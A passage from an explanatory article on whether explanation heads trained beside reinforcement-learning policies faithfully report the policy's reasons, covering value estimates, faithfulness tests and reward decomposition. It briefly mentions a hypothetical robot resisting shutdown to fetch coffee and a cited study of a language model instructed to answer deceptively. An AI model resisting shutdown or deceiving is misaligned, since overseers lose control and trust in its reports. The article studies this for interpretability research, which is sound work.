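# Do explanation heads trained beside reinforcement learning policies report the policy's reasons?

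## Policies, value estimates and the heads that explain them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and reward instead of by worked examples. Engineers use it to train programs that play video games, control robots and hold conversations. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from reading its weights why it takes one action over another. One remedy is to train an explanation head, which is an extra output or a companion model meant to explain the agent's actions. For example, when a warehouse robot turns left at a junction, its explanation head might display "to reach the charger" on the robot's screen.

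The printed words imply that a charger lies to the left, that the robot is heading for it, and that the charger is why the robot turned. The first two claims can be true while the third is false. A robot that follows the left-hand wall at every junction, for example, would also turn left and might end up at the charger, but the charger would not be why it turned. An explanation is faithful when it names what produced the action, so one that accurately forecasts where the robot will go can still be unfaithful.

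Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no consensus on how to classify explanation methods. A common taxonomy distinguishes between policies that people can read directly and explanations produced after training. Heads trained together with the policy don't fit neatly into either group. To judge whether a head's explanations are faithful, it is more useful to ask how the head connects to the action.

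### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

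*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the Q-value of an action as the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In this example, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot earns 10 points for charging and 2 for delivering a parcel. If it turns left, it reaches the charger in five steps (10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9). If it turns right, it passes the delivery point after two steps (2 × 0.9² = 1.6) and reaches the charger after twelve (10 × 0.9¹² = 2.8). The Q-values are 5.9 for left and 4.4 for right.

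The state value V is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the robot turns left 80% of the time, V is 0.8 × 5.9 + 0.2 × 4.4, or 5.6. The difference between an action's Q-value and V is its advantage: +0.3 for left and −1.2 for right. Most robots observe only part of the state and work from a history of observations, which then replaces the state in these definitions.

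### Acting on values, or only training on them

Some agents act directly on their Q-values. The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games from screen images. The network has one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 in those games, and each output estimates a Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. It learns by shrinking the gap between its estimate for the action it took and the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The Q-values are the last thing the network computes before the agent acts, so a large enough change in them changes the action.

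This works when the agent can compare a short list of actions. A robot arm that sets continuous forces at every joint has no such list, so its designers usually use actor-critic methods. One network output, the actor, produces the action, and another, the critic, estimates the state value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used version, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent acts for a period with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, in the simplest case as r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the previous state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than, say, 20% in one round of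 updates.

The critic plays no part in choosing actions once training ends, so robot builders give it information that the robot will never have. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) trains a walking robot with PPO and gives the critic the true values of quantities that the actor can only estimate. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved that a critic may use any such signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. A deployed actor that runs without these inputs cannot be using a critic that needs them.

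The critic's influence during training can still be very large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes controllers that must cope with failed thrusters. In one fault setting, a simple controller without memory succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after training with a critic that saw the true failure state, which the controller itself never saw. A breakdown of a critic's estimate therefore describes part of what trained the actor. It may not describe why the actor took a particular action, and nothing ensures that it does in situations that training never covered.

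Actor and critic may also share part of their network. Schulman and colleagues kept the two separate when they compared training objectives on simulated robots, but they also gave a combined objective for networks that share layers. Sharing is common when the input is an image, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), because what one output learns can help the other. However, errors in the critic's estimates then also alter layers the actor depends on. An explanation head that reads shared layers can affect a policy in the same way.

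### Three ways to connect an explanation head

Neural networks learn through gradients, which are computed backwards from an error at the output and give a small correction for every weight that contributed to it. If an explanation head takes input from layers that the policy also uses, its errors will normally change those layers. A stop-gradient between the head and the shared layers blocks these corrections, so the head can learn from the layers without changing them. A head's inputs, its training signal and whether its gradient reaches the policy therefore all matter.

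In some designs, the agent uses the heads' outputs to choose its action. The agent in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has a separate head for each part of the reward. Each head takes in the current state, learns from its own part of the reward and outputs a Q-value for every action. The agent adds up the Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. In the warehouse, the charging head would output 5.9 for left and 2.8 for right, and the delivery head 0 and 1.6, so the robot would turn left, with a total of 5.9 against 4.4. Without the charging head's values, it would turn right. Anyone can therefore check the explanation "to reach the charger" by comparing the totals with and without that head.

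Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built a more general version, the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model, in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. One network takes a state and an action and predicts how much of several human-chosen quantities will accumulate, such as fuel use or time spent in some region. These predictions are called general value functions (GVFs). A second network, the combiner, turns them into a Q-value. Lin and colleagues made the choice of action depend on the predictions because, they argue, comparing the predicted futures of two actions cannot by itself explain a preference, "since the agent may not consider those GVFs".

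ESP trains its prediction network on the quantities the agent observes and uses the error in predicted reward to update only the combiner. This works as a stop-gradient in the opposite direction from the usual one, because it keeps the reward error from changing the explanation. Reward therefore cannot push a prediction labelled "fuel" towards some other quantity that is useful for scoring. Updates to the prediction network do change the policy, because the combiner has no other input.

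A part of a Q-value can be on the path that produces the action without being a reason for the choice. Suppose the robot also earned 1 point per step for staying upright, whichever way it turned. That part would add 10 to both Q-values, more than charging and delivery together, but would not affect the choice. Explanations of this kind have to compare actions, as Lin and colleagues do, rather than just list the largest numbers.

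*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) places the same decomposition in PPO's value network, with one advantage estimate for each part of the reward. The estimates jointly train the actor, but the robot does not add them up to choose a movement. A bar chart of the parts could therefore look just like one from a Q-value agent but mean something different.

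A policy that writes an explanation before acting does not necessarily compute its action from that explanation, because the network may produce the same action whatever the text contains. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies driving policies that first produce a scene description, a justification and a broad manoeuvre. It counts these pieces of text as mechanistically faithful only if they are causal steps in computing the action.

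Other heads sit *beside* the policy and take input from layers they share with it. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) attached small networks to the memory state of OpenAI Five, an agent that played the team game Dota 2, to predict future events such as which enemy building a character will attack. The agent is trained with PPO and the small networks are trained on records of later events, which is the separation that a stop-gradient produces.

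Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, chose the opposite arrangement for STRAT, a head that describes the agent's situation in templated English. STRAT reads the same vector as the actor and critic, and its error is added to PPO's training objective, which is meant to improve the shared layers. Across 60 grid-world tasks, STRAT outperformed plain PPO on every task of medium difficulty and on about 40% of the hard ones. The two did equally well on the easiest tasks, and both failed on the hardest. Some robot designs also train the shared network this way. In the garment-folding system described in *Learning to Fold* (2026), every prediction head sends its gradient into the shared network, and small weights on the heads' errors keep them from dominating training.

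A *separate* model has its own parameters and learns from the agent's data. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) train a "belief map" alongside a Q-learning agent. The map learns from the agent's experience which states to expect after a given state and action. It uses the agent's Q-values to determine the next action, but sends no gradient back to the agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes StateMask, which trains a second network in parallel with the policy. This network learns to mark time steps as unimportant when random actions could replace the agent's with little effect on the final reward.

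The distinction between a head trained beside a policy and a separately trained predictor is sometimes unclear. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) trains predictors on pairs of states and actions, and these predictors can also take the agent's inner state as input. A predictor with that extra input is much like a head behind a stop-gradient.

### What deleting the head reveals

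In a trained agent with an explanation head beside its policy, shared layers turn an observation x into an internal vector h. The policy computes the action from h, and the head computes the explanation from h. Deleting the head would leave h and the action, or the probabilities over actions, unchanged for every possible observation, so the head's output never causes an action. The same argument applies to separate models. It does not apply to heads in the path of the action, such as those in an ESP agent, which needs their predictions to compute the Q-values it compares when choosing an action.

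Nasir and colleagues accept that auxiliary heads "do not affect how the agent acts at inference time". They also present STRAT's text as a readable account of what the agent believes. The two claims are compatible, but the second needs its own evidence.

The deletion argument applies to a trained agent at run time. Leaving the head out of training can produce a different agent. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forage in simulated arenas, with a head that predicted the agent's position from the memory state that the policy also used. Agents trained without the position objective did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the poorer performance to the agents' inability to predict their own position. The head's gradient apparently helped create the information that the head then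 read, and the policy seems to have relied on that information in the large arenas. The small-arena results don't show whether the policy used position there.

The argument also assumes that the policy never receives the explanation as input. If the robot's next observation includes the printed text, the explanation head can affect later actions.

An explanation head can be faithful even if it has no effect on what the robot does. A car's speedometer doesn't turn the wheels, but it gives the right speed because it is connected to something that moves with them. Suppose a pattern in the robot's shared layers represents "battery low, charger to the left". If that pattern causes both the robot's turn and the head's sentence, the sentence correctly reports why the robot turned. But the head may use different information from those layers than the policy does. The survey *Understanding AI from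 the Inside* (2026) points out that a network can carry information its later computations never use, including leftovers from earlier processing.

The clearest measurement of this gap comes from *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers took a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations, and broke the activations down into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own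 reading the most, even though it changed comparatively few answers. The difference in flipped answers was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. These figures come from one model and one task, so they show that the problem is real but not how common it is in agents that play games or control machines.

A network may use a fact even when a probe fails to read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering some parts changed the answer even though a probe could recover little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from parts that no longer affected the answer.

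The training labels are another reason for doubt. STRAT's sentences about the goal come from the simulator's task specification, which the policy never receives as input. If the agent were chasing the wrong object, the label would still name the official goal, and training would push the head to do the same. Whether the head should say the last move brought the agent "closer" is determined by the critic's estimate, and the critic does not choose the moves. Such a head learns to describe the task correctly, but its description of the policy may still be wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model policies. Training raised the match between stated and correct reasons from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but a match alone does not establish that the stated reason reflects the computation behind the decision. Establishing that requires an intervention, such as altering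 the internal fact and checking that the action and explanation change together.

A separate model that receives only states and actions is further removed from the policy, since it has no access to the policy's internals. It can match the agent's actions or Q-values without showing how the agent arrived at them. Yau and colleagues write of their belief maps, "We do not try to understand the internal computations". They aim instead to recover the future states that the Q-values take into account.

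The main designs fall under the three connections as follows, with the split critic listed apart because it affects the policy only through training.

| Connection | Design | What trains it | Does its training change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through | One Q-value head per reward part (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*) | Its own part of the reward | Yes, the agent acts on the sum |
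| Through | ESP (Lin and colleagues) | Observed quantities; reward trains only the combiner | Yes, the predictions feed the Q-values |
| Beside | Decoders of OpenAI Five's memory (Raiman and colleagues) | Later game events and rewards | No |
| Beside | STRAT (Nasir and colleagues) | Simulator facts and the critic's estimates | Yes, through the shared layers |
| Separate | Belief maps (Yau and colleagues) | States the agent visits | No |
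| Separate | StateMask (Cheng and colleagues) | Final reward when random actions replace some of the agent's own | No |
| Critic only | One value estimate per reward part in PPO (*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*) | Its own part of the reward | Yes, through the advantage estimates |

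## What a faithful report is and how it is tested

In a hypothetical example, a robot learns in a series of simulated rooms. Each room has a door worth 10 points five steps away on one side and a parcel worth 2 points two steps away on the other. The sides vary from room to room, and the episode ends when the robot reaches either object. A lamp always stands beside the door. The policy recognises the door by its shape and ignores the lamp. An explanation head beside the policy learned from labels that name the object closest to where the robot stops. The lamp is always slightly closer to that spot than the door is, so the head outputs "going to the lamp".

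This head is right about what will happen, because the robot ends up at the lamp every time. A head can also be right or wrong about what the agent *estimates* will happen. If someone locks the door, the agent's Q-value for walking towards it stays at 5.9 (10 × 0.9⁵) until the agent learns otherwise. A head that output 0 during that time would misreport the agent's estimate, even though 0 is correct for the locked room. A head can also be right or wrong about what made the agent choose, and the lamp head is wrong about this because the lamp had no part in the choice.

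*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. "Going to the lamp" is very plausible, since anyone watching sees the robot stop at a lamp. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, so its output is plausible but has no guarantee of being faithful. A head that learns from an observer's labels is much like that generator.

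### Reasons as intended outcomes

Testing a claim about an agent's reasons for a choice requires a definition of those reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines them through intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

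The robot's choice works the same way. Walking to the door is worth 5.9, and walking to the parcel is worth 1.6 (2 × 0.9²). Suppose the robot would receive the door's 10 points on the fifth step even if it went for the parcel. Going for the parcel would then be worth 1.6 + 5.9 = 7.5, which is more than 5.9, so the robot intended to reach the door. Suppose instead that the robot would reach the lamp either way. Reaching the lamp earns no points, so going for the parcel would still be worth only 1.6, which is less than 5.9. Reaching the lamp was therefore a side effect.

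Ward and colleagues write the condition as an inequality between expected utilities:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is one it could have followed instead, and Y is a set of outcomes. The definition needs sets because one outcome may not be enough of a reason to act. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but would keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. The set must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as joining the charity's mailing list. An agent can also intend an outcome that is only a step towards its goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were guaranteed to stay on anyway.

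*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a competing definition for agents with perfect information. Such an agent intends a set of states if its policy maximises the probability of reaching them from wherever it starts. If the lamp and door are always together, a policy that maximises the chance of reaching one also does so for the other, so the robot would count as intending both. Ward and colleagues' definition separates the two because it depends on what the agent would do if it already had the outcome.

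Applying that definition requires knowing what the agent values, and the training reward can be a poor guide to this. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. Their main game example is CoinRun, in which the agent was trained on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

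Few trained networks are optimal under every intervention, and fixing one outcome can change other things too. Ward and colleagues show this with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for.

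Intention also concerns outcomes, whereas many explanation heads name inputs. Suppose a different robot used the lamp as a landmark for finding the door. The lamp would then be a cause of its turn but not its goal. If someone moved the lamp, this robot would follow it, as would a robot whose goal was the lamp. Their behavior would differ only once they reached the lamp, where one would stop and the other would keep looking for the door. Researchers therefore have to specify whether "lamp" names a goal or a cue before they can judge whether the report is correct.

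### Tests that the lamp explanation passes

In a small simulated world, researchers can compute the exact value of every action and compare a head's numbers with it. The lamp head gets full marks if it also predicts arrival in five steps and a return of 5.9. This tests accuracy about the world, so it can penalise a head for faithfully reporting an agent's mistaken estimate. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar objection to scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation should cover a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones.

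Comparing the explanation with the agent's own actions and values avoids that problem but still doesn't test whether the explanation gives the agent's reasons. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) train two extra critics for a finished policy, one to estimate future reward and the other to estimate the risk of breaking a safety rule. They add these estimates to a graph that summarises the agent's behaviour, and use "fidelity" for how well the graph matches the agent. In a navigation task without attacks, the graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions, and its risk estimates had a normalised error of 44.5%.

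An explanation is consistent if its parts add up to the agent's value estimate. The lamp head could split the robot's 5.9 into 5.9 for the lamp and 0 for everything else. This explanation would be consistent, and it would remain so if the parts had any other labels.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* proves that if text drives a policy's action, it must agree with the scene, with its own earlier steps and with the action. But text can pass all these checks even if the policy does not use it to choose the action. In 200 driving samples, reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when an annotator judged the reasoning unchanged or worse.

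A simulation test gives an observer the explanation and asks them to predict what the agent will do in new cases. In new rooms where the lamp still stands by the door, an observer without the explanation might guess that the robot goes to the nearer parcel. One who expects it to go to the lamp predicts every turn correctly, so the lamp head passes easily.

The observer's knowledge of the task can also inflate the score. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) found that on familiar classification tasks, a language model acting as the observer may score well just because it knows the right answers (*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*). They therefore built a test around Crafter, an open-world survival game, with one policy that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. A language model turns each explanation into five predictions about what the agent will do after a specific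 change to the game state, and the researchers run the policy to check them. Explanations from an unaided language model scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. Because the predictions come from the explanation, an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a broader strategy.

### Moving the lamp

A robot that follows the door and a robot that follows the lamp make exactly the same moves in the training rooms. The report "Going to the lamp" is true only of the second robot, but no test of behaviour in those rooms can expose the error when the first robot's head gives it. To expose it, someone has to move the lamp. When the lamp is beside the parcel, the first robot still walks to the door, and an observer who relies on the head predicts the wrong direction.

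One such test may not be enough. Another robot might follow either object but prefer the door when the two are apart. It would seem to follow only the door until someone took the door away. Testing for this means showing each object alone as well as both in different places.

Researchers often delete things instead of moving them. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual fidelity test for reinforcement learning agents: researchers remove the inputs or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They may also remove those marked as unimportant and check that performance barely changes. Erasing the lamp would show that the lamp head's report is unfaithful, since the robot would still walk to the door. A fall in performance is harder to interpret, because the edited scene may be unlike anything the network has seen, and that alone may lower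 performance. Removing time steps has a different limitation. If random actions at one moment would lose the game, that moment matters to the result, but this doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did.

Deletion tests can also favour explanations made by a similar procedure. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) evaluates maps that rate parts of the screen by covering or altering them and observing the agent's output. The researchers left out a deletion test because they thought it too similar to the way the maps were made. Instead, they started from a fully obscured screen, restored the parts in order of the importance the maps gave them, and tracked the agent's confidence.

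Experimenters can also intervene on activations, as they have with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. In the lamp example, they would change the internal pattern that represents the lamp's position and check whether the robot's turn changes as the explanation implies. This can separate the lamp's effect from the door's without changing the room. However, an edit may change several internal representations at once or produce a state that no real scene would cause. When a driving policy writes a plan before acting, an experimenter can edit the plan instead. If the plan determines the action, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

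### Controls and human judgement

A head's score means little unless we know how well a head with no access to the policy would score. An input-only control learns from the same labels but receives only the observation. In the lamp rooms it would output "going to the lamp" just as reliably, so the original head's perfect score is no evidence that it reports anything about the policy. Another control is a head that reads a network with random weights. The Atari study of saliency maps uses the same idea in its sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when researchers randomise the network's weights. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the agent learned.

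*Why2Speak* tests language-model policies that reason in writing by comparing complete reasoning with shortened reasoning and with neutral filler. These controls separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any text at all. A head that beats its controls probably draws on the policy's internals, but it may draw on information that the policy ignores.

Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject improved user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would perform better because they would learn which answers to trust, although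 the highlighting never reflects what the model used.

How well people seem to understand a robot depends heavily on the question they are asked. Shefin and colleagues asked participants what a simulated robot would do in a risky state, why it had acted and whether it would succeed. Participants who saw only the two critics' values at single moments answered 74% of these questions correctly for robots with one safety method, but only 40% of them could pick the safer of two robots. For a second safety method, the figures were 69% and 93%. Each group had 30 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

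Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scores the faithfulness of language models' explanations by intervening on the models' activations. The scores rose with plausibility, which another language model rated. The researchers urged caution because they had tested few models. A correlation across models also would not identify which individual explanations were wrong.

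### Testing saliency maps in Atari games

Many researchers had drawn conclusions about agents' reasons without such interventions. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Of 90 papers, 11 used these maps to support a total of 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

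Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games that let them edit the game state and have the game redraw the screen. The test images were therefore ones the game could produce, unlike the blurred or masked images used to make the maps. The agents were actor-critic networks trained for 40 million steps.

The first test used Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the maps light up around it. A popular explanation was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the highlighting reflected a general concept of a tunnel, it should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. It also changed when they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. These results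 show that the highlighting depended on location. They do not show whether the agent aimed at tunnels, because the test did not measure its paddle movements.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to differing degrees, so the maps had highlighted an input that did affect its behaviour. Yet the highlighting on the score varied over time almost as it had before. Changes in highlighting correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and only one of the correlations was statistically significant. The intensity of the highlighting therefore gave almost no indication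 of how the agent would respond when the score changed.

In the third test, measurements over 1,000 frames did not support the visual impression that enemies in Amidar were highlighted more when they came close. That impression had suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. The correlation between distance and highlighting ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies, and it stayed between −0.06 and 0.04 when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

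Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested in separate experiments. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, so it doesn't establish that every saliency map is misleading. An explanation head's output can be tested the same way if someone first turns it into a prediction that could fail.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

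Different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks each of eight published criteria into three components. The first is the set of comparisons, such as the original input against a copy with some features removed. The assessment rule then determines what counts as a good response from the model, and the aggregation rule combines the results into one score.

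They used a made-up model with four input features to prove that three well-known criteria can contradict one another. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and they rate as follows on the three criteria.

| Two features ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
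|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. Infidelity here measures how well the importance values predict the effect of removing each feature alone, and the first explanation's values of 12, 3, 2 and 1 match those effects exactly. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the top two features remain. Features 1 and 2 do badly on it because they produce a score of only 1 by themselves. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the top two features are removed together.

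Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria measure different things. They call faithfulness "incompletely specified" because an explanation that names some features could mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. When the lamp and door stand together, the lamp alone would be enough to attract the robot that follows either object, but removing the lamp would change nothing. The explanation "because of the lamp" is therefore correct if it means that the lamp was enough, but wrong if it means that the decision depended on the lamp.

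The choice can matter in practice, as their case study of rejected loan applications shows. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be introduced, assigns 2 to each factor in the combination. A notice limited to two reasons would then list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

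Evaluations of language models face the same kind of disagreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that every explanation simplifies, so a tester who looks hard enough can always find an input on which it fails. They proposed replacing a yes-or-no verdict with degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and ranges of input.

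Shanklin and colleagues analyze explanations that rate or select input features, and tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. They do not analyze interventions inside the model.

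## Splitting the reward into named parts

Intervening inside a model is easiest when the numbers that determine its action already have names. Reward decomposition names them by learning a separate value estimate for each labelled part of the reward, such as charging and delivery for the warehouse robot. When a car in a racing game swerves, separate estimates for progress and collisions can show whether heading for the finish or avoiding an obstacle mattered more, which a single Q-value cannot show. Saulières counts ten works that explain actions through expected reward, often by this method.

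Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, replaced the single reward with a vector that has one entry for each named type c. The agent still tries to collect as much total reward as possible:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the discounted reward of type c the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The parts add up to the whole because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for parts with different weights. But the equation holds only if every part is calculated for the same policy after the first action, and some learning rules break this condition.

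### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three rules. Each one updates part c after the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r_c and arrives in state s′:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The step size α controls how far the estimate moves, and a′ is an action in the next state. The rules differ only in which action they use for a′.

Suppose the robot now starts in a one-way corridor, one step before the fork where it chooses between the 10-point door and the 2-point parcel. At the fork, the door is still worth 5.9 and the parcel 1.6, so under the best policy the robot goes to the door. Stepping forward from the corridor is therefore worth 5.3 (10 × 0.9⁶), all of it from the door.

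The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) uses the a′ that is best for each part alone. The door part's value converges to 5.3, as if the robot will go to the door, and the parcel part's value converges to 1.5 (2 × 0.9³), as if the robot will go to the parcel. The total is 6.8, which the robot can never earn because it can't reach both. This error can also change what the robot does. If the corridor had a side exit worth 6 points straight away, the robot should take it, but an HRA agent would walk on because it values continuing at 6.8.

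*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* introduced HRA to speed up learning, not to explain actions. Each part of a reward typically depends on fewer features than the total, so a network can learn that part's value more easily. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an HRA policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

The drSARSA rule uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any random exploratory move. Russell and Zimdars proposed this approach in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) for subagents that report their Q-values to a central arbitrator. They also found that the overall behaviour is worse when each subagent does its own Q-learning, which is HRA's rule. According to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they showed this with a counterexample.

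Suppose the robot goes to the parcel 10% of the time during training, to explore. The drSARSA estimates are then 4.8 for the door and 0.1 for the parcel. Engineers usually switch exploration off after training, so the finished robot never goes to the parcel, and its explanation describes a policy it no longer follows. Less exploration would shrink the error. However, an explanation that compares actions also needs accurate values for the actions the agent doesn't prefer, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

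Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) finds the action with the highest total and uses it for every part. At the fork, that action is to go to the door, so the door part converges to 5.3 and the parcel part to 0. These are the amounts collected by the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the rule from an algorithm for cooperating agents. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a later method for deep networks that also chooses the next action by the total.

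| Rule | Next action used in the update | Door part | Parcel part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for each part separately | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| drSARSA | The one the agent takes in training | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| drQ | The best one for the total | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's parts converge to the correct values. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning: the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares do not. Then, with probability 1,

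Q_c(s, a) → Q_c^π*(s, a) for every part, state and action,

where π* is the optimal policy. The totals are the easy half of the proof, because the drQ updates add up to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. The parts are harder. Early in training the greedy action keeps changing, and each change gives the parts a new target. After a finite number of updates this stops being a problem, and each part then only has to learn the value of a settled policy. If two actions tie for best, their totals match but their parts may not, so there may be no single correct split.

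The theorem applies to tables, which store a separate number for every combination of state, action and part. Juozapaitis and colleagues also built drDQN, a version of the deep Q-network that uses the same rule. The theorem does not cover drDQN, because a neural network changes its estimates for many states at once.

### From differences to reasons

A *reward difference explanation* (RDX) subtracts one action's estimate for each part of the reward from another action's. In this example, the agent prefers action A to action B.

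| | Goal | Speed | Crash | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 9 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 6 |
| Action B | 5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference (A − B) | +4 | +1 | −3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

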